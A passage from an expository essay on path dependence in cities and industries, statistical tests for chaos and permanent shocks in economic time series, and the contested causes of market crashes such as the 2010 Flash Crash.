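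The influence of history also depends on scale. Lin and Rauch find that, with a few important exceptions, temporary disasters do not change the relative sizes of cities or large regions. There is more evidence that history affects where single industries locate, and more still that it affects how neighbourhoods fare. For instance, a cholera epidemic in one London parish in 1854 still predicts differences in house prices there. One likely reason is that neighbourhoods in the same city share a climate, a harbour and a labour market, so geography gives none of them much advantage over the others. Lin and Rauch caution that nobody has yet established why scale makes a difference.

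The type of shock also matters. Bombing destroys buildings but leaves people with a shared idea of where the city should be. Takeda and Yamagishi think this is why studies of wars usually find recovery and studies of other shocks often do not. The Roman evidence fits their explanation, since people had probably lost that shared idea by the time towns returned to Britain.

An early lead does not guarantee that a city stays ahead. St Louis had been a trading centre for nearly 75 years when Chicago was incorporated as a town, and it had the better rivers. But investors expected Chicago to become the gateway to the West and built a canal and railways there, and by 1880 it had overtaken St Louis. Someone forecasting from either waterways or past size would have picked St Louis.

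In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson (2020) fitted a model of trade, migration and agglomeration to American data going back to 1800, then varied the historical conditions. They concluded that small changes would have substantially altered where Americans live and how productive the economy is. Lin and Rauch describe this as high sensitivity to historical shocks. It is path dependence rather than chaos, because early events in the model help select one of several long-run patterns. The alternative outcomes come from the model, so they are only as reliable as its estimate of how much people gain from being close together.

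### The long shadow of a single industry

History can also affect how well an existing city does. Bradford and Leeds, neighbours in the north of England, were similar in size and industry around 1800. Bradford came to specialise in worsted, a woollen cloth, while Leeds made textiles, machinery and many other goods. Leeds is now the economic centre of Yorkshire, and Bradford's productivity is about 40% below the national average.

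*The Death and Life of Great British Cities* (Heblich, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this pattern holds more widely, using about 400 early settlements in England and Wales identified from old maps. It measures specialisation with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of each industry in local employment. A town with ten industries of equal size scores 0.10, and one with five scores 0.20. A rise of 0.10 in a town's 1881 score lowers the productivity of its firms around 2020 by 24%. A town's size in 1881 is a weak predictor of its later success.

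Heblich and colleagues allowed for national trends in each industry, since specialised towns may have declined only because their industries did. Towns may also have specialised for reasons that harmed them later, so the researchers predicted each town's specialisation in 1881 from its mix of trades in 1817 and the national growth of those trades. This makes a causal interpretation more credible, as long as the early mix of trades had no other lasting effect on productivity. Specialisation may have harmed towns by limiting invention. Judging by patents, specialised towns produced fewer inventions and drew less on ideas from other industries. Engineers in Leeds borrowed across industries when they adapted textile machinery for use in locomotives and farm equipment.

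In a model based on these estimates, the productivity gap between the north and south of England and Wales would be about 20% instead of 35% if specialisation had no such long-run effect. The model also implies that specialisation brings gains at first and larger losses later, so a town council that cares mainly about the next decade would choose differently from one that cares about the next century.

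### Neighbouring places and false patterns

Morgan Kelly (2019) raised a statistical objection to research of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, income, religion and much else. If a historical variable and a modern one are both high in the north, they will be correlated across hundreds of districts even if they have nothing to do with each other. Standard formulas treat each district as independent evidence, so they exaggerate how unlikely the correlation is to arise by chance.

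Bleakley and Lin's data contain 3,480 county observations in 53 river basins. If all counties in a basin always moved together, there would be only 53 independent observations, and the true margin of error would be about eight times (the square root of 3,480/53) that given by a formula that treats every observation as independent.

Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals, most of them about how events long ago affect modern incomes or attitudes. He replaced the historical variable with spatial noise, meaning random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

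Defenders of persistence research can reply that the problem lies in study design and does not discredit the whole field. A researcher can compare only places close to one another, remove smooth trends across the map, and calculate margins of error that account for similarity between neighbouring places. Noise that varies smoothly over hundreds of miles cannot easily produce an effect that appears at one bend in a river and not at the next. These remedies work only if the researcher correctly judges how far the similarity between neighbours extends, which is often disputed.

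The portage study holds up well against this criticism. Bleakley and Lin removed smooth trends in latitude and longitude, treated each river basin as a single cluster, and tried several other ways of allowing for similarity between neighbouring places, with similar results. They also tested made-up portage sites further up the same rivers and found no significant effect there. The criticism hardly applies to the air hub study, which relies on a change over time at known dates. That study's weakness is that it covers only one hub.

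The study of bombed Japanese cities is more vulnerable to bias, because American bombers could not reach the far north and postwar growth may have differed between regions for other reasons. Its margins of error are probably too narrow because they treat the 303 cities as independent, but the finding that Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their old trends does not depend on those margins. Juhász compared the same regions before and after the blockade, which removes permanent differences between northern and southern France but not differences in how fast they were already changing. The study of Roman towns compares only two countries, which matters more than how many grid squares it uses.

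Among the newer results, the British productivity estimates need the most care. Textile towns cluster in Lancashire and Yorkshire, so anything else that held back those counties in the twentieth century could look like an effect of specialisation. Heblich and colleagues control for latitude, longitude, transport and access to markets, and report that no single industry drives the result. Comparing only neighbours, such as Bradford and Leeds, would be a more demanding test of whether the 24% figure holds.

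## Statistical tests on economic and financial time series

Researchers can compare Bradford with Leeds, but there is only one US economy and one world market in pounds and dollars. Economists who study how such systems respond to their own past therefore have to work from time series, such as quarterly output or daily prices. They have used these series to test whether irregular movements are chaotic and whether temporary shocks have permanent effects.

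### Reconstructing a path from past values

A chaotic economy might have several interacting variables, of which a researcher observes only one. Past values of that variable can substitute for the others, as Barnett and Serletis explain in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*. The researcher groups each observation with the few before it to form a short history. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that if the true system has *d* dimensions, histories of 2*d* + 1 values are generally enough to recreate its dynamics.

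The logistic map shows why this works. Starting from 0.300, it produces 0.840, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, which look random. But in a plot of each value against the one before it, all the points lie on a single arch, whereas random numbers would scatter over the whole square.

The correlation dimension helps distinguish chaotic series from random ones. The researcher treats each history, a run of consecutive values, as a point and calculates the share of pairs of points that lie within a small distance of each other. The researcher then halves the distance and recalculates the share. If the points lie along a curve, the share falls by roughly half, indicating a dimension of 1. If they fill a square, it falls to roughly a quarter, indicating a dimension of 2. As the histories are made longer, the estimated dimension keeps rising for a random series but levels off for a chaotic one.

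The physicist David Ruelle argued that this method can recognise chaos only if the dimension is well below 2 log<sub>10</sub> *N*, where *N* is the number of observations. That limit is 4 for 100 observations and 5.8 for 800. Barnett and Serletis report a study by Frank and Stengos that put the dimension of daily gold and silver prices between 6 and 7. The limit is 6.8 for ten years of daily prices, or about 2,500 observations, so that estimate is too high to be good evidence of chaos.

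A more direct sign of chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent, which means that nearby paths separate exponentially. Researchers can estimate it by finding two similar histories at different dates and tracking the gap between them. Noise inflates the estimate. If two histories differ by 0.001 and random shocks are about 0.01 in size, the gap will be about 0.01 one step later, a tenfold increase caused by the shocks rather than by chaos.

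In 1992, Nychka and colleagues proposed a method that is less affected by noise. It fits a flexible function, such as a neural network, that predicts each value from earlier ones. The function's slope at each date shows how much a small difference would grow by the next date. For the logistic map the slope is 4 − 8*x*, and its absolute values at the five points above are 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. Their product is about 20, so a small gap grows about twentyfold in five steps. The average exponential rate is ln(20)/5, or 0.60 per step, not far from the long-run value of 0.69. With several lags, matrices replace the slopes.

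The BDS test, named after the economists Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman, checks whether observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Suppose that any two observations have a 30% chance of being close together. If they are independent, two runs of three observations have a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of being close at all three places. If 5% of pairs of runs match, the observations are not independent. Chaos is one possible reason, but a share price that moves a lot in some months and little in others will also fail the test, even if chance determines every move.

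### The dispute over chaos in the money supply

The best-known claim of chaos in economic data concerns the US money supply. In *The aggregation-theoretic monetary aggregates are chaotic and have strange attractors*, Barnett and Chen (1988) studied Divisia indices, which give more weight to types of money that are more useful for payments. They used tests that physicists had developed for controlled experiments with very large samples (Barnett, Bella et al., 2022).

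Ramsey, Sayers and Rothman (1990), in *The Statistical Properties of Dimension Calculations Using Small Data Sets*, objected that economic series are much shorter. Using a procedure for dimension calculations that Ramsey had helped develop, they found "virtually no evidence" of simple chaotic attractors in the series examined up to then. DeCoster and Mitchell later confirmed Barnett and Chen's finding, but Montoro and Paz (1997), in *Detecting Macroeconomic Chaos*, applied two graphical tests and found no chaos in one of the Divisia series.

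Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1995), in *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error*, applied five tests to monetary series and found that different tests gave different results for the same data, and that the same test could give different results at different sample sizes.

Tests for nonlinearity and chaos are hard to evaluate on real data because the process that generated the data is unknown. In *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos*, Barnett, Gallant and colleagues (1997) therefore simulated data from five processes, one of them chaotic, and emailed the series to experts in each test without identifying the process behind each one. The samples had either 380 or 2,000 observations. Each test detected some processes better than others. The five tests also had different null hypotheses, and only one tested for chaos itself,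 so two tests could disagree without either being wrong.

Even when these tests detect chaos correctly, none of them can show whether it comes from inside the economy. Barnett and Serletis point out that an economy with no chaos of its own could still behave chaotically because of the weather, for example through its effect on harvests.

### Nonlinearity is common, but chaos is hard to see

In *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance*, LeBaron (1994) surveyed nearly ten years of this research. Most studies found nonlinearity, meaning that the response to a change is not proportional to it, but LeBaron found no convincing evidence of chaos. Brock had also judged the evidence for simple chaos in postwar US national product weak.

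Much of the nonlinearity comes from familiar patterns that can arise without chaos. Large price movements tend to follow large ones and small movements follow small ones, although their direction remains hard to predict. The economy also behaves differently in expansions than in contractions. Two studies that LeBaron cites found that nonlinear methods added little to forecasts of macroeconomic data.

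Failing to find chaos is weak evidence that it does not exist. Macroeconomic series typically have between 100 and 800 observations, and to see whether nearby paths separate, a researcher needs dates when the economy was in nearly the same state. Suppose the state has five dimensions, values are spread evenly, and two states match if they differ by less than a tenth of the range on each dimension. The probability that two quarters match is then about 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3,000. In 50 years of quarterly data, a given quarter has only about a 6% chance of matching any other. Going further back adds observations, but from an economy with different industries, laws and ways of measuring output.

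Financial markets produce plenty of data, but traders compete to remove any pattern that would reveal chaos. LeBaron illustrated their incentive with Wednesday pound-dollar exchange rates from January 1974 to July 1992. A trader who knew only whether the pound would rise or fall each week would have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year with compounding. If each trade cost 0.5%, which LeBaron thought was more than five times the real cost, the trader would still have made about 30% a year.

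Even these forecasts would not be good enough to establish chaos. To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher has to measure how quickly accurate short-term forecasts get worse. Traders with forecasts that accurate would buy before each rise and sell before each fall until the pattern disappeared. Prices would therefore show little chaos whether or not the behaviour behind them was chaotic.

LeBaron suggested looking beyond prices. In daily data on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1988, a model of trading volume and volatility was stable overall, so the effects of shocks faded. But when volume was low, small differences could grow from one day to the next. The differences shrink again when volume rises, so this is not chaos. It does suggest that the same news could have a larger effect on some days than on others.

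### Tests that can reject chaos

The economists Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton developed a test whose null hypothesis is chaos, indicated by a positive Lyapunov exponent. It estimates the exponent by the neural network method and gives a margin of error. In *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* they applied the test to the national output of several countries and rejected a positive exponent in many cases. They suggested that outside shocks may explain business cycles better than chaos does. In *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents* (2003), they also rejected chaos at the 1% level in most of their daily stock return series.

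The test's rejection of chaos in stock returns is only weak evidence against it. If past returns hardly help to predict the next one, the fitted function is almost flat and the estimated Lyapunov exponent is negative. A slope of 0.05, for instance, gives an exponent of ln 0.05, or about −3. The test would probably also reject chaos in the logistic map if applied to only every twentieth value, because neighbouring observations would then seem unrelated. Output depends more visibly on its own recent past, so rejecting chaos in output is stronger evidence against simple chaos.

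Noise can also make a regular system look chaotic. Schittenkopf, Dorffner and Dockner (2000), in *On Nonlinear, Stochastic Dynamics in Economic and Financial Time Series*, found it practically impossible, even in simple systems, to distinguish chaotic from periodic motion when random shocks affect the system itself. They doubted that sensitive dependence has a useful meaning in a system under constant random shocks.

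Chaos can pass for noise just as easily. *Market Makers and Risk Aversion* (2026) models a market without any random shocks, in which the price interacts with the inventory of market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. When the dealers dislike risk, the price becomes chaotic. The natural unit for such a series is the Lyapunov time, in which a small gap grows by a factor of about 2.7. Four statistical tests, including BDS, checked 30 simulated price paths for any departure from independent random numbers:

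| Time between observations | Paths that at least one test rejected as random |
|---|---|
| 5 Lyapunov times | 30 of 30 |
| 23 Lyapunov times | 29 of 30 |
| 33 Lyapunov times | 13 of 30 |
| 46 Lyapunov times | 2 of 30 |
| Shuffled prices, for comparison | 1 of 30 |

At 23 Lyapunov times, the main remaining pattern was that calm and turbulent periods came in clusters, as in real markets. A standard random model of changing volatility accounted for this clustering so well that the residuals looked like pure noise. An analyst with only those observations would have had no reason to suspect chaos. The chaotic model does not show that real prices are chaotic, and nobody knows what the Lyapunov time of a real market would be.

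### Claims of chaos in prices recorded trade by trade

Infrequent observation may hide chaos that more frequent observation might reveal. Sandubete and Escot (2020), in *Chaotic signals inside some tick-by-tick financial time series*, tested this on 14 currency pairs, using every change in the best price that buyers offered. For each pair they took the busiest and the quietest day of November 2018, which gave about 12,000 to 133,000 observations a day. They reported signs of chaos in all 14 pairs.

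Their detailed results are weaker than that. The estimated exponent was positive and statistically significant on both days for only six pairs. For five others it was significant only on the quiet day, and for the Swiss franc against the yen it was not significant on either day. For the remaining two pairs it was positive on one day and negative on the other. Even among the six, the estimate for the euro against the pound was at least 17 times as large on the quiet day as on the busy one. A stable chaotic law should give more consistent results within a single month.

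The way returns were measured is also a problem. Each return covered between 9 and 16 hours, but a new one appears to have been calculated at every tick. Two successive returns would then cover almost the same hours and be nearly equal even if prices moved purely at random. Only one or two non-overlapping returns of this length fit in a day. Running the same procedure on simulated random prices would show how much of the apparent chaos comes from the method.

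Earlier studies of high-frequency data do not support the claim either. Barnett and Serletis describe work by Abhyankar, Copeland and Wong, who studied returns on four major stock indices in late 1991 over intervals as short as 15 seconds. The tests found nonlinearity in every series but no simple chaos. Sandubete and Escot themselves list several later studies with similar results, though these recorded prices at fixed intervals instead of at every tick.

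Other positive findings depend heavily on the model. *Neglected chaos in international stock markets* reports noisy chaos in daily returns from six countries between 2003 and 2014, but only when the model lets returns and volatility affect each other. Because volatility is not directly observable, the evidence is only as reliable as the assumptions used to infer volatility.

Recent work has mostly assumed chaos. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (Takemoto, 2025) trained neural networks on series from Lorenz's three equations and used them to trade Bitcoin in data from January and February 2025. The strategy did better than simple models based on past correlations. This does not test for chaos, because a network can learn patterns that also occur in non-chaotic prices. *Kaldor–Kalecki Business Cycle Model* (Orlando, 2025) reports that downturns in a simulated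 economy look just like the US recessions of 1949, 1953 and 1958. But a model based on random shocks might match those recessions as well.

The evidence therefore counts against simple chaos strong enough to help forecasters, but it does not rule out more complicated chaos involving many variables. Forecasters would have to treat this second kind as noise. It would still matter to governments, because changes in lending rules or taxes might affect swings that arise within the economy but would not stop shocks from outside it.

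### Unit roots and permanent shocks

Whether shocks have permanent effects is a separate question, and the answer can be yes in an economy without any chaos. Let *y*<sub>t</sub> be the percentage gap between output and its earlier trend in year *t*, and let *e*<sub>t</sub> be that year's shock:

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *ρ* *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub>

If *ρ* is below 1, the effect of a shock fades. If *ρ* equals 1, the series has a unit root and every shock has a permanent effect. Here is what happens after a single recession that lowers output by 4%:

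| Years after the recession | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 0.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| *ρ* = 0.95 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −2.4 |
| *ρ* = 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

In the last row, the economy grows at its normal rate after the recession but never returns to its old trend. To do so, it would have to grow faster than normal for a while. The usual test for this catching up, by Dickey and Fuller, checks whether growth tends to be higher when output is low.

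The test does not distinguish the last two rows well. With a true *ρ* of 0.95 and 100 years of data, the estimate of *ρ* − 1 would typically be about −0.05, with a standard error of about 0.03. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is then about −1.6, but it must be below about −2.9 to reject a unit root. A typical sample would need more than 300 years of data to reach that level, so a failure to reject a unit root is weak evidence that shocks are permanent.

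Results also depend on how researchers treat rare, large events. According to Barnett and Serletis, Nelson and Plosser concluded in 1982 that most macroeconomic series have a unit root. Perron found in 1989 that most of the same series return to a trend if the test allows one break in the trend, as may have happened in the crash of 1929. On Perron's account, ordinary shocks fade, while a very large one can have lasting effects.

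In a process with positive feedback, *ρ* can exceed 1 for a time, so the effects of a shock grow. Perles Ribes (2026), in *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series*, gives the example of a tourist resort, where each new road or air route changes how fast the resort can grow afterwards. Standard tests assume a fixed process and often miss such growth in short annual series. Perles Ribes proposes measuring the shape of the growth path instead. In simulations of 80 periods, this method detected 97% of series with mild explosive growth and gave no false positives for series with a unit root. However, it gave false positives for 30% of series in which random shocks to the growth rate had accumulated.

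Hysteresis occurs when a temporary cause has a lasting effect, and a unit root alone does not establish it. If a new technology permanently raises output, output has a unit root, but the cause is permanent too. Evidence of hysteresis also has to show that the cause went away.

### Recessions that lower output for good

Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, made hysteresis a central topic in macroeconomics. US unemployment fell from 10.8% at the end of 1982 to about 7% in 1986, but in much of western Europe it stayed high. Blanchard and Summers proposed that wage bargaining was preventing a recovery. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and a recession forces it to dismiss 10. The remaining 90 then negotiate a wage that protects their own jobs, and the 10 who lost theirs have no say. When demand returns, the 90 get higher pay and the firm does not rehire.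 In the extreme case, wages are set each year to keep only the current workforce employed, so employment has a unit root.

This explanation fits the difference between Europe and the United States, where unions had less influence over wages. But European countries also had generous unemployment benefits and strict rules on dismissal, which might have raised unemployment even without a recession. Unemployment later fell substantially in Britain and several other countries, so the effect was long-lasting but not always permanent.

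Research on output has found similar persistence. *Inflation and Activity* (Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers, 2015) examined 122 recessions in 23 countries over 50 years. After about two thirds of them, output stayed below its earlier trend even once the economy had recovered. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) reviewed this literature and concluded that economists should stop treating long-run growth and business cycles as separate subjects. A recession can lower the economy's later capacity to produce by reducing investment, research and workers' skills.

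The trend before a recession is an unreliable guide to how the economy would have grown without the recession. If a boom makes the economy grow at 3% a year when it can sustain only 2%, extending that trend for ten years produces an apparent loss of 9% even if the recession did no lasting harm.

The recession and the later weakness may also have a common cause. An oil shortage, for example, can start a recession and make production more expensive for years. Fernald, Hall, Stock and Watson (2017), in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, attributed most of the slow US recovery to weak productivity growth and a falling share of adults in the labour force. They judged both trends, which had begun before the financial crisis, to be largely unrelated to it.

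To address this objection, researchers have looked for recessions with a known, temporary cause. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers found that output often stayed low even after recessions that central banks had deliberately caused to reduce inflation. *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020) studies countries with fixed exchange rates, which have to follow another country's interest rates whatever the state of their own economy. When rates rose for this reason, output was still lower more than a decade later. This is stronger evidence of hysteresis than the average over all recessions, although higher foreign rates may also affect a country through trade.

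The 2020 pandemic, which was unrelated to earlier productivity, caused one of the sharpest recessions on record. US output fell by about 9% in half a year and unemployment reached almost 15%, but within two years unemployment was below 4%. After the previous peak of 10% in 2009, unemployment took more than six years to fall below 5%. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2023 that US output had exceeded its pre-pandemic forecast, while world output was still about 3% below its own.

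The US recovery from the pandemic shows that even a very deep recession need not have a lasting effect on output. One likely reason is that government support kept households and firms solvent, and no banking crisis restricted lending afterwards. The weaker recovery elsewhere is harder to interpret. Europe, for example, had an energy crisis in 2022 before it had fully recovered, so the pandemic cannot explain all of its later losses.

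## Explaining market crashes after the event

Even though exchanges record every order, the causes of market crashes are harder to find than the cause of the 2020 recession, which was obvious. An investigator has to establish what triggered the crash and what made the market vulnerable, then judge whether another trigger would also have caused a crash. Regulators need that judgment to choose between forbidding certain sales and making the market more resilient.

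### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, and by about 3 p.m. most had recovered. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No economic news explains either the sudden fall or the recovery.

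The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. The fund manager Waddell & Reed wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market, so it set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote a report reconstructing what followed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds figures for the worst seconds.

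| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-mini prices fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
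| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to where they were before the drop |

Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had traded, it would try to sell 1,800, and if 100,000 had, 9,000. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program could sell faster just as buyers were disappearing. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. According to the official summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000.

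Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind each trade to measure how much selling the market's middlemen could absorb. Over the four days ending with the crash, the 16 busiest middlemen, the high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Most of the excess went to traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Anyone with the same records could have seen the middlemen's limits on 5 May, but could not have known from them that Waddell & Reed would test those limits the next day.

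### Why the accounts name different causes

Waddell & Reed denied that its sales were disruptive. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off, and that the price had risen during part of its selling. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

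In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his home in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so that other traders believe supply or demand has changed. According to the criminal complaint, excerpted on the legal blog BrokeAndBroker, Sarao kept sell orders for up to 3,600 contracts in the market from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on the day of the crash. He placed them a few steps above the current price so that nobody would accept them, and they made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders. The CFTC (2015) valued the orders at close to $200 million and alleged that the selling pressure they created contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

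Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, so no trial tested whether he caused the crash. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted using the technique about 14 times on 6 May 2010, but he did not admit to causing the crash.

The timing gives little support to the prosecution's case against Sarao. He cancelled the large orders at 2:40:12, just before the steepest fall, and removing sell orders should, if anything, have relieved the pressure. But he kept placing smaller spoof orders until 2:45, and buyers he had frightened earlier may already have left. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders far from the current price affect later prices and found little or no relationship. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. Because trading programs are secret, however, they could not rule out that some were watching those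 distant orders and withdrew because of them.

High-frequency traders may also have contributed to the crash. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in an early draft of *The Flash Crash* that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they report that high-frequency traders traded in the same way as on the previous three days, and they avoid causal claims because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. Both findings can be true, because a rule such as "never hold more than a few thousand contracts" is harmless on a normal day but harmful when there are hardly any other buyers.

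Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, trace the market's weakness to the links between exchanges. Normally, traders who notice a price gap between two exchanges buy on the cheaper one and sell on the other, so a large seller on one exchange indirectly reaches buyers on the others. When those traders stop, the seller has to rely on buyers on that exchange. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. This order fits the theory, although a shortage of buyers could have caused both.

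Many of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Waddell & Reed's hurried sale is the best candidate for the trigger, while the middlemen's small capacity and the fragile links between exchanges made the market vulnerable. It is less certain whether another trigger would have had the same effect. In its summary of a study of market fragmentation, the CFA Institute warns that another flash crash could happen "albeit with a different catalyst". Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions that day could have tipped the market, much like a grain falling on a sandpile. That seems too strong, because they also compare the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the exchange handled a record number of messages, yet no flash crash occurred. The crash probably required a large and hasty sale, but not necessarily Waddell & Reed's.

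Even the recovery has two possible causes. Most accounts credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later, until they were 90 seconds old and the system began to label them as delayed. The recovery came immediately after the labeling began. The pause and the labeling happened so close together that we cannot separate their effects by timing.

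### Sales too small to explain a crash

Waddell & Reed's sale amounted to about 1.5% of an average day's trading in US shares and index futures. Many economists would expect a sale of that size to have almost no effect, since by their rule of thumb selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by at most 1%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this rule greatly underestimates the effect in busy markets. They reckon that events unfold about 225 times faster in the stock market as a whole than in a typical single stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. They estimated the price effect from some 400,000 orders in individual US stocks and applied it to five crashes:

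| Crash | Predicted by the rule of thumb | Predicted by Kyle and Obizhaeva | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | 1.4% | 46.4% | 25% |
| October 1987 | 0.6% | 16.8% | 32% |
| George Soros's sales, 22 October 1987 | 0.01% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 0.4% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Kyle and Obizhaeva's predictions are much closer than the rule of thumb, but the actual falls still range from about half the predicted size to eight times the predicted size. They attribute part of the difference to speed, because brokers spread the forced sales of 1929 over weeks, while Waddell & Reed sold in minutes. They chose crashes for which the size of the sales later became public, so the sample contains no large sales that weren't followed by a crash. The size of a sale can therefore account for a particular crash, but the sample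 can't show whether such sales usually cause crashes.

The dispute matters most for October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 32% in a week. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall to limit losses. In a simple version, a fund worth 100 must not fall below 80, and it keeps three times the difference, 60, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth 94 and may hold only 3 × 14 = 42 in shares. It still has 54, so it sells 12, which pushes prices down for every other insured fund. From 15 to 20 October, portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of shares and futures, about two thirds of an average day's volume.

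Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, replied that its users had sold only 0.2% of the stock market on the worst day. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that these sales were still enough to cause about half of the fall, which leaves the other half to be explained by bad news about takeover laws and the trade deficit, and by breakdowns in trading. The losses in other countries are harder to explain. Richard Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month, and few of them had much portfolio insurance. Fear may have spread from New York, in which case the insurers' sales explain the other countries' losses only indirectly.

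In August 2024 the vulnerability was debt in yen. Investors had borrowed yen at interest rates near zero to buy assets abroad that paid more, which is known as a carry trade. Someone who borrowed 16 million yen in early July, at 160 yen to the dollar, could buy $100,000 of US shares. By 5 August a dollar bought only about 142 yen, so the same debt came to almost $113,000. The Bank of Japan had raised its interest rate to 0.25% on 31 July, and weak US employment figures came out on 2 August. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% on 5 August and rose 10.2% the next day.

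Such a small rise in interest rates can hardly have removed an eighth of the value of Japan's largest companies, and the quick rebound suggests that investors who had to repay debts did much of the selling. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimate yen carry trades at very roughly $250 billion, but much of the borrowing is done through contracts that do not appear in loan statistics. The two pieces of news arrived two days apart, and no one can tell whether either would have caused the crash on its own.

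### Large price moves without news

Reporters find a reason for almost every large market fall. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989) found it difficult to attribute more than a third of the variance of US stock returns to economic news. Many of the largest daily moves came on days without major news.

Later studies with finer data report an even larger unexplained share. Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) report in *Riding Wavelets* that only 4.3% of sudden jumps in stock prices coincide with news. They also classify jumps by what happens before and after them. After a surprise, trading leaps and then dies down, whereas a jump that traders generate among themselves tends to build up first. About half of the jumps look like surprises by this measure, but Aubrun and colleagues think that many of these are reactions to a jump in another company's shares, so this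 figure probably overstates the role of outside news.

*Warp speed price moves* (2026) seems to contradict this, with an estimated 91% chance of a jump on days when a company announces its earnings and under 4% on other days. But earnings announcements are rare. A company that reports four times in a year of 252 trading days will have between three and four jumps on those days:

4 × 0.9106 ≈ 3.6

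On the other 248 days it will have about nine:

248 × 0.0367 ≈ 9.1

Nearly every announcement moves the price, yet more than 70% of the days with price jumps have no announcement. Companies usually publish earnings when the main market is closed, so a study limited to regular trading hours will find even fewer jumps that coincide with news.

A wider search can also find more news. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (Songrun He, 2026) covers the US market almost 24 hours a day from 1997 to 2020 and uses a language model to choose a news story to explain each jump and sort the stories into five topics, such as economic data and geopolitics. An investment strategy based on these topics did better than strategies that assigned topics at random, so the labels contain real information. They do not prove that each story caused its jump, because dozens of stories appear in any busy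 hour and a person or model looking for a plausible cause will usually find one.

Some causes become public too late to appear in the first explanations of a crash. On Monday 21 January 2008 share prices fell all over Europe. The French bank Société Générale had just discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up bets of €50 billion on European share indices, and that morning it began to sell them. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that the sales were large enough to account for the whole fall, though prices were already dropping when the bank started. The bank did not announce the sales until 24 January, so commentators explaining the fall on the day could not take them into account. "Without news" therefore means that researchers found no public event, but a large private order may still have been responsible.

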